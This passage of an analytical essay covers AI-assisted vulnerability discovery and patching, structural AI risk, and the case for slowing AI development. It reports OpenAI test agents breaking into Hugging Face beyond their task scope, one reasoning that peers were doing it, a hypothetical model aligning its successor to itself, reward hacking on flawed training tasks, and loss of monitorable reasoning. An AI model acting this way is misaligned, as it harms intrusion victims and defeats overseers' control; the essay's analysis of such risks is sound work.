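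Critics have interpreted the numbers less favorably. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and he objected that Anthropic would not release details. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, counts only 217 fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It also reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between early September and early November but only 15 fixes.

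The figure of 217 counts entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard's total for the same date was 629. VulnCheck also compares the fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws, although maintainers didn't know about most of them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the criticism against the dashboard and found it partly right and partly based on a misreading. He also notes that outsiders can't see the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. The 12% is therefore a reasonable estimate for open-source software but may be far too low for the programme as a whole.

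There is also a dispute about how many of the findings are worth fixing. The outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real. But according to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automatic scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. They rated six as low-severity and had yet to assess the other nine. The two results are compatible because the firms count a bug as real even if its maintainers are unlikely to fix it. Maintainers still have to spend time on every report they reject.

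Organisations can move faster when they control the code and can pay people to repair it. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes how the company assigned more than 250 people to find and fix flaws across its systems as urgently as in an emergency. OpenAI also reports that its Codex Security tool had scanned more than 30,000 codebases, and that human reviewers among the tool's users had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed. None of these figures comes with a count of the flaws that remain, so they don't give a success rate. But they suggest that much of the delay in open-source projects comes from a shortage of people rather than the difficulty of the repairs.

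Both companies have begun to help with the later steps. Anthropic plans to shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that in one part of Daybreak, security engineers review the models' findings before maintainers see them. Trail of Bits, the security firm that supplies many of the engineers, reports in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that the first week's work found hundreds of bugs and led to 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects.

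Better alignment could shorten some of the wait for patches. Maintainers have good reason to read an AI-written patch closely, because a harmful change to a widely used program would reach everyone who installs it. If developers could show that a model never slips a new flaw into its patches, maintainers could safely review less of its work. But they would still have to decide whether a change suits their project, and users would still have to install it.

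### A published patch also helps attackers

People who find a flaw usually tell the maintainers privately and keep it secret until a patch is ready. Publishing the patch gives attackers a good idea of where the flaw was, which puts anyone who hasn't installed it in more danger. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working attacks, so defenders have less time to patch and secrecy protects them less.

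Keeping reported flaws secret is also getting riskier. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that different finders increasingly come across the same flaw. From January 2027, the company will therefore normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45. It will agree on separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. A shorter deadline gives attackers less time to exploit a flaw before it becomes public. But if maintainers can't keep up, more flaws will become public before there is a patch.

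In October 2026, defenders faced two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Either flaw let an attacker without an account run code on a web server, even if the site's own code was secure. The security company Calif found one of them with OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found both. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI spent two months coordinating maintainers, researchers and security companies, while PHP's maintainers led work on the fixes.

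The details leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned disclosure. The Hacker News (2026) reports that PHP released emergency updates the next day, and that only updating fully protected a server. Attempts to exploit the flaws emerged at about the same time. Servers that ran PHP through mod_php, an Apache web server module, were most at risk because an attack on them could work before any of the site's own code ran.

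The preparation clearly helped, because patches were available within about a day of the leak. The amount of damage AI prevented is harder to estimate, because we don't know whether criminals would have found the flaws on their own. They plausibly would have, since two companies found the same flaw independently.

### Installation is slow and can break things

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when maintainers release a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it. Many systems can remain vulnerable after the release. In July 2026, the maintainers of WordPress, a program for building websites, released a patch for a flaw that a researcher at Searchlight Cyber had found. Many sites updated automatically, but Searchlight Cyber says that millions remained vulnerable.

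Large organisations have trouble keeping up too. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. By 13 November, the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, thinks that easier discovery almost certainly explains some, but not necessarily all, of the rise in serious flaws.

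Installing patches quickly is also risky. Hendrix and Faler describe a suggested, but not established, link between the rush to patch and a series of outages in November at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency and Apple. A hospital or power company can't restart its computers whenever a patch appears, and it has to check that the patch won't break anything essential. AI can help write and run those checks, but someone still has to accept the risk of an outage.

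Defenders can avoid some of this work by reducing a program's attack surface, the parts that an attacker can reach. If a server drops a feature that nobody needs, attackers can't get in through flaws in that feature, including flaws that no one has discovered yet. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, October 2026) reports on Anthropic's use of Claude for this purpose in 25 open-source projects. Maintainers still have to make the changes, but the security researcher Halvar Flake called the approach "the one thing that reliably works".

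### The attack on Hugging Face

Since some flaws will always remain, defenders also have to catch intruders. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At the time, Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system of AI agents that ran the whole attack, collecting credentials and moving through several internal computer clusters over a weekend.

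AI helped the company detect the break-in. Its monitoring system uses a language model to separate real warning signs from thousands of harmless daily events, and a combination of these signs exposed the intruder. Responders then used AI agents to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and distinguished real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days.

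People still had to act on the results. Staff closed the flaws that had let the attacker in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Hugging Face also improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

The responders first tried leading models through other companies' paid services. To analyse the attack, they had to send these models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face explains that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. This also meant they could do the analysis without sending the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company.

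The models that refused were behaving as their developers intended, so they were not misaligned. But safeguards that reduce misuse can also reduce the protection aligned AI gives defenders, as they did here during an emergency. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the head of security at Noma Security, said the problem was the lack of a way for verified responders to get past the safeguards, not the safeguards themselves.

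Removing the safeguards for everyone would help attackers too, and Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards. Developers can instead check who defenders are before giving them fuller access. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that by October, Anthropic had combined Glasswing and its programme for verifying security professionals into three levels of access. This helps only if defenders apply before they need it, and an attacker who steals a verified account gets the same access. Hugging Face recommends that defenders also keep a capable model ready on their own computers. No provider can lock them out of an open-weight model, but attackers can download it just as easily.

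### The flaws that remain

How much all this protects an organisation depends on how many usable flaws remain. Suppose a company's software contains 1,000 flaws and defenders fix 99% of them in time, which leaves 10. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding at least one is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). If defenders fix 99.9%, one flaw remains and the chance falls to 5%.

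| Share fixed in time | Flaws left | Attacker's chance if each flaw has a 5% chance of discovery | Attacker's chance if each flaw has a 20% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 5% | 20% |

Fixing the first 900 flaws barely protects this company, and most of the benefit comes from the last few. The table also shows that if better AI raises attackers' chance of finding each flaw from 5% to 20%, defenders have to fix 99.8% of the flaws to keep the overall chance of a break-in at 36%, near its old level.

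Real companies can partly make up for unpatched flaws with monitoring and separate layers of defense. If monitoring stops half of the attacks before they do any harm, the chance that each flaw leads to a successful attack falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the overall chance with 10 flaws left falls from 40% to 22%. If an attacker has to break through two systems, with an independent 40% chance of success against each, the overall chance is 16%.

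Attackers also leave most known flaws alone. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks using only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, or about 0.5%. Attackers may have used others undetected, and the rate could rise as AI makes attacks easier. But a large backlog is dangerous even at a low rate. If each flaw had a 0.5% chance of giving an attacker a success, an attacker facing 1,000 unfixed flaws would have a 99% chance of at least one success, compared with 5% for 10 flaws.

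The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently matters too. If they use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws. This helps defenders who patch everything they find, because an attacker's model would probably miss the remaining flaws as well. But if defenders have a backlog, the flaws they have found and not yet fixed are the ones an attacker is most likely to discover. According to the Glasswing figures, many open-source projects have such a backlog.

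### Will good AI beat bad AI?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former longtime chief AI scientist, is the best-known defender of the view that good AI will beat bad AI. In a 2024 interview with *Time*, he said that smarter, well-behaved AI systems would take down badly behaved ones, much as police and armies deal with dangerous people. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar case in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), where he urged governments and companies to use AI to defend against people who misuse it.

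This view often assumes that AI gives attackers and defenders the same skills. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it said the model was better than all but the most skilled people at both finding and exploiting software flaws. If both sides gain equally, the side with more money, computers and experts should win, and that is usually the defenders. Their successes also last longer, because once everyone has installed a patch, no attacker can use that flaw again, and anyone who relied on it has to start over.

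AI can help attackers and defenders find flaws equally quickly, but attackers can use a flaw at once, while defenders must wait for maintainers to fix it and for the fix to be tested and installed. Flaws may not run out soon, because programmers keep writing new code and each new generation of models can uncover flaws that earlier ones missed. OpenAI found in its Linux work that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. Faster discovery on both sides could therefore favour attackers for some years, even if it eventually favours defenders.

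LeCun's argument also requires defenders to have AI about as capable as the attackers'. The usual reply is that defenders will get capable AI first, as the Glasswing partners did. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* supports this but suggests that the head start is shrinking. It found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, similarly found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber skills close to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

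By August the gap looked smaller still. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, more than Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai delayed the release of the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls and gave selected security partners access first. Two weeks is very little time to repair software around the world, and even several months may be too short. In November, some maintainers had still not dealt with serious flaws that Anthropic had reported more than 90 days earlier. A commentary in Lawfare concludes that governments can't keep dangerous models away from attackers and should concentrate on making computer systems more secure. Even on that view, a longer head start helps, because defenders can finish more of that work before attackers catch up.

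Defenders also benefit from having more computing power. A $1.2 million search of Linux would be expensive for most criminals but cheap for a large company, and the resulting patches protect everyone who installs them. OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in credits, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*. The advantage is smaller than these sums suggest, because an attacker doesn't need all 948 flaws. At the average cost in OpenAI's run, finding one flaw costs about $1,300. More computing power also doesn't speed up the steps that people have to do.

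Defenders have to obey laws that attackers ignore. In many countries it is a crime to break into someone else's computer, even to remove malware, so a company that could patch a stranger's vulnerable server usually has to ask the owner to do it. Police can sometimes act where companies can't. The Lawfare commentary describes Operation Endgame, an international police effort that disrupted a network of hacked WordPress sites used to spread malware, but it compares such operations to mowing a lawn, because the criminals come back. Acting legally also gives defenders some advantages. They can share information and buy computing power openly, and they can call the police, as Hugging Face did.

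The objection that good AI may never reach small organisations is harder to answer. Hugging Face had engineers who could run a large model on the company's own machines during an attack, and a bank can hire 1,000 contractors, but a village water company can do neither. OpenAI acknowledges that security teams for critical infrastructure have long had too few resources. Free tools help those who have time to use them. Anthropic now offers free scans to open-source projects, for example, but somebody still has to fix the problems the scans find.

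Small organisations gain more from protections that require nothing of them, such as automatic updates. Companies that handle traffic for many websites can also block some attacks on their customers before the customers have installed a patch. Cloudflare, one such company, worked with others to prepare protections before the PHP disclosure. But millions of WordPress sites stayed vulnerable in July, so these measures still leave many organisations exposed, and an attacker who wants to cause widespread harm can choose the weakest of them.

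If the attacker is a misaligned AI rather than a person, it can also ignore the law and take over poorly protected computers, so those two objections still apply. The need for comparable capabilities becomes a much bigger problem. Defenders have a head start over criminals because leading developers get the best models first, but the misaligned system may itself be the best model, and nobody outside the company would have had time to prepare for it. Defenders would then have to rely on older or weaker systems that they had more reason to trust. Greater computing power would help only as long as the misaligned system didn't control much of it. Hugging Face's responders used an open-weight model to investigate an attack by OpenAI's models, which suggests that defenders don't always need the most capable AI. But they did so after the intruder had got in, and they could still trust the computers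 running their model.

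## Can aligned AI prevent harms that nobody intends?

Structural failure has no attacker for defenders to look for and try to stop, and everyone involved may mean well. An aligned AI system doesn't prevent harm that results from the combination of many principals' reasonable choices. It could still help indirectly, by warning people or by helping them make and keep agreements.

### A race between developers with obedient AI

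Suppose two developers, A and B, each have an AI system that does exactly what its developer wants, and a new model that is very good at finding software flaws. Each can release the new model now or wait six months while maintainers repair the flaws it has found. Waiting protects everyone, including the developers, but whoever releases first takes customers from the other. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

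| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A releases now | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing now and only 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and nothing by waiting. Releasing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

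Honest advice doesn't solve the problem. If A asked its AI system what to do, the system could correctly explain that both companies would be better off if they both waited, but advise A to release.

Now suppose a verifier that both developers trust can check whether either is preparing a release, and each promises to wait as long as the other does. If A cheats and the verifier catches it in time, B releases too and A gets 1. If the verifier misses it, A gets 4. When the chance of detection is q, cheating is worth 4 − 3q on average and waiting is worth 3, so A does better by waiting if q is above one third. The verifier has to be much more reliable if an undetected release is worth much more. If it were worth 30, because the winner would take most of the market, the verifier would have to catch more than 93% of attempts.

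A binding commitment changes the payoffs. Suppose both developers sign a contract that imposes a penalty of 2 on anyone who releases early. If the other developer waits, releasing early now brings 2, compared with 3 for waiting. If the other also releases early, it brings −1, compared with 0 for waiting, so waiting is better in both cases. If the authorities detect only half of early releases, the penalty has to be 4 to average 2 per early release.

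Both developers have to accept such an arrangement first. A developer that is confident of winning may prefer to race, and a third developer that hasn't signed could take customers from both. Even with a good verifier, each developer has reason to release if it expects the other to break the promise.

### Gradual disempowerment

A race between companies might be over in months. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower structural failure, in which people lose control of their institutions without any AI system trying to seize it.

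Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, boycotting companies and going on strike, and partly because these institutions need people. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work.

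AI could remove that need. If it did most jobs better and more cheaply than people, companies that kept their staff would lose to companies that didn't, and wages would stop being the main way people get money. People would also have less deliberate control, since striking puts no pressure on an employer that doesn't need the workers.

Something similar could happen to governments. They now need workers to pay taxes, people to serve as soldiers and officials, and a public that mostly obeys the law without force. This gives them a reason to educate citizens and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If AI systems also ran its army and police, it would have no soldiers who might refuse to fire on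 a crowd. The comparison doesn't show that decline is inevitable, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

One institution can sometimes correct another, as when governments regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues expect these checks to weaken together. Companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. A government could tax the companies and share out the money, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income at the same time as the state stopped relying on their taxes.

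By the end of this process, people might be comfortable but have little say in anything important. In a worse version, they can't afford basic necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to extinction. No step requires a misaligned AI system. Managers who replace workers with AI and officials who automate their offices all get what they asked for. Those who refuse fall behind, as does a developer that waits while others continue.

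### Would aligned advisers warn people in time?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. When wages disappear, income goes to the people who own the companies and machines. Aligned AI systems could invest for these owners, and governments could tax the AI systems' earnings. On this view, the more likely result is that a few people hold enormous power, which is a different but still serious danger.

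Those few people would have strong reason to stop the process before it disempowered them too. A head of government with a truthful AI adviser would learn well in advance if current policies were going to leave the government powerless. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so their leaders should be able to coordinate, and the gradual pace of change would give them time to respond. The essay's guess is that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

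The strength of this reply depends on whom the adviser works for. An AI system that a ministry has bought will probably answer to the ministry rather than to the minister or the public. Formal control may also mean little in practice. For example, British officials do many things in the monarch's name that the monarch never decided.

Even a loyal adviser may be unable to help. Suppose one company lets AI systems make all its decisions, while a competitor insists that people approve each one. If AI decides in seconds and people take days, the competitor will lose business. Its adviser can explain why, but may find no way for the managers to keep control without losing customers. Like the two developers, the managers need a rule that binds both sides.

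People may also choose AI advisers that don't warn them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to build the most plausible story in which everyone loses power. In that story, about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs sell systems that flatter their users and play down distant dangers. Truthful systems are available, but most people don't want them.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out organised opposition. All the feedback in their account makes the problem worse, but people have often fought over new technologies and changed how society used them. Jedlička expects that just anticipating very advanced AI could cause major social conflict.

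This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly. But people need leverage to resist, and they have the most while employers and governments still depend on them. Aligned advisers would therefore help most if they got people to organise early, when the danger would still seem remote to many.

### Tools for foresight and cooperation

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes a more positive case. It recommends speeding up the uses of AI that could help people avoid catastrophe, instead of waiting for the market to develop them. Having a tool even a few months earlier could matter if it then arrived before the danger it protects against. Four of the paper's proposals are relevant to structural failure.

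| Tool | How it could reduce structural risk | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Leaders see dangers coming, and rivals can work from the same expectations | The forecasts are accurate for events without close precedents, rivals trust them, and someone is able to act on them |
| Negotiation | AI systems find deals that people miss, and can use secret information without revealing it | A deal exists that every party prefers to no deal, and each party believes the system is neutral |
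| Verification of agreements | Each party can check that the others are keeping their promises | Inspectors get real access, nobody can tamper with them, and they detect cheating early enough for others to respond |
| Help with public reasoning | People can find out which claims and sources are reliable | People use accurate tools even when the answers are unwelcome, no one slants the tools, and officials respond to an informed public |

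The condition on forecasting is hard to meet. A forecasting system can build up a record on thousands of elections and prices, because the answers arrive within months. But the question of whether a new kind of AI system will destabilise a government may arise only once, and a good record on elections is weak evidence that the forecast will be right.

If rivals did trust the forecasts, however, an agreement that had looked impossible to enforce might become easy to enforce. Suppose the two developers each believe that an undetected release is worth 30, when it is worth 4. A forecast that corrected this mistake would lower the detection rate needed to enforce the agreement from 93% to 33%.

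Verification changes the race most directly. Developers and governments resist inspections partly because an inspector might leak their secrets. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes trusted AI intermediaries that check compliance but can't disclose what they see to the other side. Alignment helps offset structural risk here, because the arrangement works only if both sides have good evidence that the inspector does its job and nothing else. If the inspector's developer could secretly give it new orders, it would be useless to everyone else.

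The same tools can also do harm. Forethought warns that better coordination could help a small group gain power over everyone else. Tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort, in which each side tries to be the first to make a terrible threat that it can't take back. They might also commit humanity to choices it would later regret.

### Experiments with AI mediators

Group discussion is easier to study than treaty verification because researchers can give an AI helper to some groups and not to others. The best-known system is the Habermas machine, which a team led by Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024.

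*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI mediation works. The members of a small group each write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these rankings to pick a winner in a simulated election. In practice, the members voted on a few of the best drafts, criticised the winning statement, and voted again after the system revised it. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

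*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that the research involved 5,734 UK residents, who rated the AI system's statements as clearer, fairer and more informative than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that, overall, more than 56% preferred the AI statements. The groups also ended less divided than they began. After the revisions, the statements gave minority opinions somewhat more than their proportional weight.

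People may like a statement that isn't a good decision. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation, in which people work out their own views together.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) measured whether 138 groups of three people correctly chose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew some facts that the others didn't, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so the members had to pool what they knew. In two thirds of the groups, an AI facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and suggested alternatives when people seemed to be agreeing too quickly. The facilitator didn't know which candidate was best.

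Without the facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed on the right candidate, compared with 52 of 92 groups (56.5%) with it. It made no difference to accuracy whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. Only the groups where it wrote to everyone together revealed significantly more of the hidden facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 instead of 1.7.

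AI facilitators helped less when people disagreed about what mattered. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two Google DeepMind studies with 879 people. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money between charities, and their choices determined where $7,200 in real donations went. AI facilitation didn't significantly increase agreement, even though groups that agreed more had more influence over the donations.

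Participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they felt it included everyone, but it did not make participation more equal. The facilitators also shifted the share of money going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants reported more trust in the process under the conditions where this steering happened.

The hiring groups shared a goal but lacked information, which the facilitator helped them bring out. The charity groups had different priorities, and five minutes of better-organised discussion did little to reconcile them. Neither experiment gave anyone a reason to break an agreement after making it, so the results provide little evidence about a race. The facilitator's steering is a bigger problem for rivals than for the charity groups. If a mediator can shift the outcome while making everyone feel fairly treated, a government has good reason to refuse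 one that a competitor may have influenced.

The number of people who can take part is also limited. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion changes. The paper explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Kulveit and colleagues likewise suggest developing AI delegates that could argue for people's interests and keep up with faster competitors.

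### Groups of aligned agents

A world of AI delegates would depend on how they behave together, and early tests are not reassuring. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a paper from November 2026, describes four studies from that year:

- Shen and colleagues compared single agents with organisations of agents, using models that Anthropic had trained to follow its written principles for Claude. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively but did worse on ethical criteria.
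- Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared cooperative goal. Private communication could lead the agents to pursue conflicting goals and make the group perform worse, although talk of collusion didn't always lead to collusion.
- De Marzo and colleagues found that conformity could drive a population of agents towards the opposite of the position that each took by default.
- Bajaj and colleagues changed only the order in which agents interacted, and this substantially altered the group's decisions.

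Conformity may have contributed to the attack on Hugging Face too. The paper quotes an investigation of OpenAI's agents by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, but then reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue."

The four studies define alignment differently, and none established that its agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. They therefore show that safety training for single agents may not carry over to a group, but they do not show that perfectly aligned agents form harmful groups. The race between developers shows that this is possible in principle, because each obedient system gives its developer sound advice and both developers still end up worse off.

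Before governments let AI delegates negotiate for them, somebody should test the delegates together, with different partners and in different orders. Testing each delegate alone would miss these effects.

### What the case against alignment proves about structural harm

The November paper claims that alignment has no well-defined target, that developers can't guarantee that a system meets a target in every situation, and that meeting one wouldn't be enough to make society safe. The third claim is the most relevant to structural harm, but parts of the other two also matter.

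The first claim is mainly about whose values an AI system should follow and how anyone could know them. Part of it also adds to the argument about gradual disempowerment, because AI systems can change the values that people later use to judge them. If widespread use of AI made people more willing to hand over decisions, the systems could go on satisfying everyone while people's control declined, and surveys of people's satisfaction with AI wouldn't reveal the decline.

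The second claim mostly concerns misalignment. The paper cites mathematical proofs that no general procedure can check every sufficiently complex AI system for every property that matters. These proofs would be a problem for treaty verification if an AI inspector had to be trustworthy in every conceivable situation. But they concern the worst case, and the paper accepts that developers can achieve narrow goals under restricted conditions. An inspector with one fixed task, running on hardware that both sides have examined, is a much easier case.

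For the third claim, the paper describes how actions that look harmless can combine to cause harm. Ensign and colleagues studied software that sends police to areas where they have recorded crime. More police record more crime there, so the software sends still more police, and this can run out of control even if every record is accurate. AI can also overwhelm institutions by making ordinary actions quick and easy. A person who once needed days for a legal filing can now produce hundreds. The open-source maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down its reports of software flaws had a similar problem, although the reports were meant to help them.

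In one of the paper's examples, hackers get a series of individually permissible answers from an aligned system and use them to break into an unfamiliar target. This is misuse rather than a structural harm, because the hackers intend the harm.

The paper's strongest point is that alignment doesn't automatically carry over from a single system to a group of systems, or from the group to a society. So solving alignment wouldn't make other protections unnecessary. Aligned AI may still partly make up for weaknesses elsewhere, because a protection can reduce a risk without guaranteeing safety. The paper recommends watching for harmful effects after release and preparing institutions to respond, and aligned AI could help with both.

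### Advice or incentives?

How much aligned AI can reduce structural risk depends on why institutions fail. Some fail because their leaders don't see a danger, or because nobody has put together what different people know. Better advice helps in these cases, as it did in the hiring experiment. Others fail even though their leaders understand the danger, because anyone who acts alone will lose.

Suppose five points of the invented 15% structural risk from the earlier examples come from leaders who don't see the danger, and ten come from leaders who see it but would lose by acting alone. If alignment succeeds in 80% of worlds, perfect advice that every leader followed would remove at most four points. A trusted verifier could reduce the other ten, but only if rivals agreed to use it. If they agreed in a quarter of the worlds where alignment succeeds, and the verifier halved the ten points there,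 it would remove one point overall (0.8 × 0.25 × 5). If they agreed in three quarters of those worlds, it would remove three.

In races, the main obstacle is probably incentives. The two developers already know they would both be better off waiting, and a more intelligent adviser would tell them the same thing. In gradual disempowerment, advice matters more at first, because the losses are distant and easy to overlook. Later, people may understand their position well but have little bargaining power left.

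Aligned AI can make an agreement easier to design and check, but it can't make developers sign one they expect to lose from. Governments can change that expectation, for instance by penalising early releases whether or not a developer has agreed to wait.

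## How much does slower AI development reduce the danger from weak alignment?

Slowing AI development reduces the risk from misalignment only if people use the extra time for work they would otherwise have skipped or rushed, and that work makes the next systems safer. When both conditions hold, strong institutions offset weak alignment by making developers wait.

### What people could do with more time

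Some of the work that slower development would allow is ordinary, such as cleaning up training data. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives this example in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026. Companies train models on many programming tasks. Some have no honest solution, so a model can earn its reward on them only by cheating. Companies look for such tasks and fix or remove them, but perfect data isn't their highest priority while they are racing. With more time, they could make the data much cleaner, and models would probably learn fewer bad behaviors.

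More time would also let developers choose safer but less efficient designs. Today's models do much of their reasoning in written text, called a chain of thought, which people and other AI systems can read. A future model might instead pass its thoughts forward as numbers that nobody can read, sometimes called neuralese. Kokotajlo imagines that this is five times as efficient. A developer in a close race could hardly refuse that gain, but one with more time could keep the readable design and accept slower progress. Kokotajlo calls this kind of sacrifice a safety tax and compares it to the cost of putting seat belts in a car.

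A developer with time can also discard a bad model. Suppose a company catches a model trying to align its successor to itself instead of to people. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, recommends withdrawing the model and waiting until the company has a good remedy, which might be retraining it or starting again with a different design. Kokotajlo expects several such interruptions on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Four interruptions of four months each would take 16 months, more than a company could spare if its rivals were three months behind.

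Slower development also leaves more time for tests between capability steps. At full speed, a model could be helping to build its successor before anyone had studied it properly. The AI Futures Project has proposed that companies wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. Researchers would have that time to look for faults before the model had a chance to sabotage their work.

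Companies could also use the extra time to improve security. The AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from able to stop a determined government from stealing their models. A thief might remove a model's safeguards or run it without the monitoring that kept it under control. If companies improved security quickly while slowing everything else, they might be able to protect the most dangerous capabilities by the time they reached them.

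Kokotajlo doubts that all this would be enough, even over a decade, if people had to do the research alone. He is more hopeful if, during that decade, developers build AI systems that are about as good as human researchers and honestly try to help. A billion of them thinking at 100 times human speed could plausibly solve the problem in a few years. So most of the benefit he expects from delay depends on AI that is already very useful but not yet dangerous.

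### Why a month late in the process may be worth more

Suppose human researchers complete one unit of safety research a month, and AI later makes them three times and then ten times as productive. A six-month delay would add six units of research now but 60 at the last stage, when researchers would also be studying systems more like the ones they are worried about.

*distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises rough research notes that use this reasoning. The notes are for a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals and must decide when to use its lead. By default, the company should pause when its AI systems are just capable enough to take over AI research and safety work. This advice assumes that the company can control weaker systems until then, and that most of the danger therefore comes later.

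The gain is smaller if people have to check what the AI systems produce. Suppose checking takes a quarter of the time on each project and AI can't speed it up. Making the rest ten times faster would make the whole project only about three times faster, because 1/(0.25 + 0.75/10) is about 3.1. Six months would then add about 18 units of research instead of 60. The roadmap also predicts that human understanding will become the main limit, and gives this as one reason not to wait until AI is even more capable.

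Going too fast is also more dangerous late in AI development, when each new system can do more harm. The AI Futures Project therefore criticises rules that limit AI research to a fixed share of a company's computing power. Such a rule adds most of its delay while AI is still fairly weak, when extra time helps least.

Saving all the delay for late in AI development is risky. A company might lose control of its systems earlier than it expects. A government that planned to act later might change its mind, or still be arguing about whether AI has reached the critical point after AI has passed it. Acting early also gives officials practice. Members of the AI Futures Project agree that governments should try a moderate slowdown now and slow development aggressively by the time AI fully automates coding. They disagree about whether an aggressive slowdown today would do much good.

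### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes five situations that differ in how much governments and companies are willing to do (*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, 2025).

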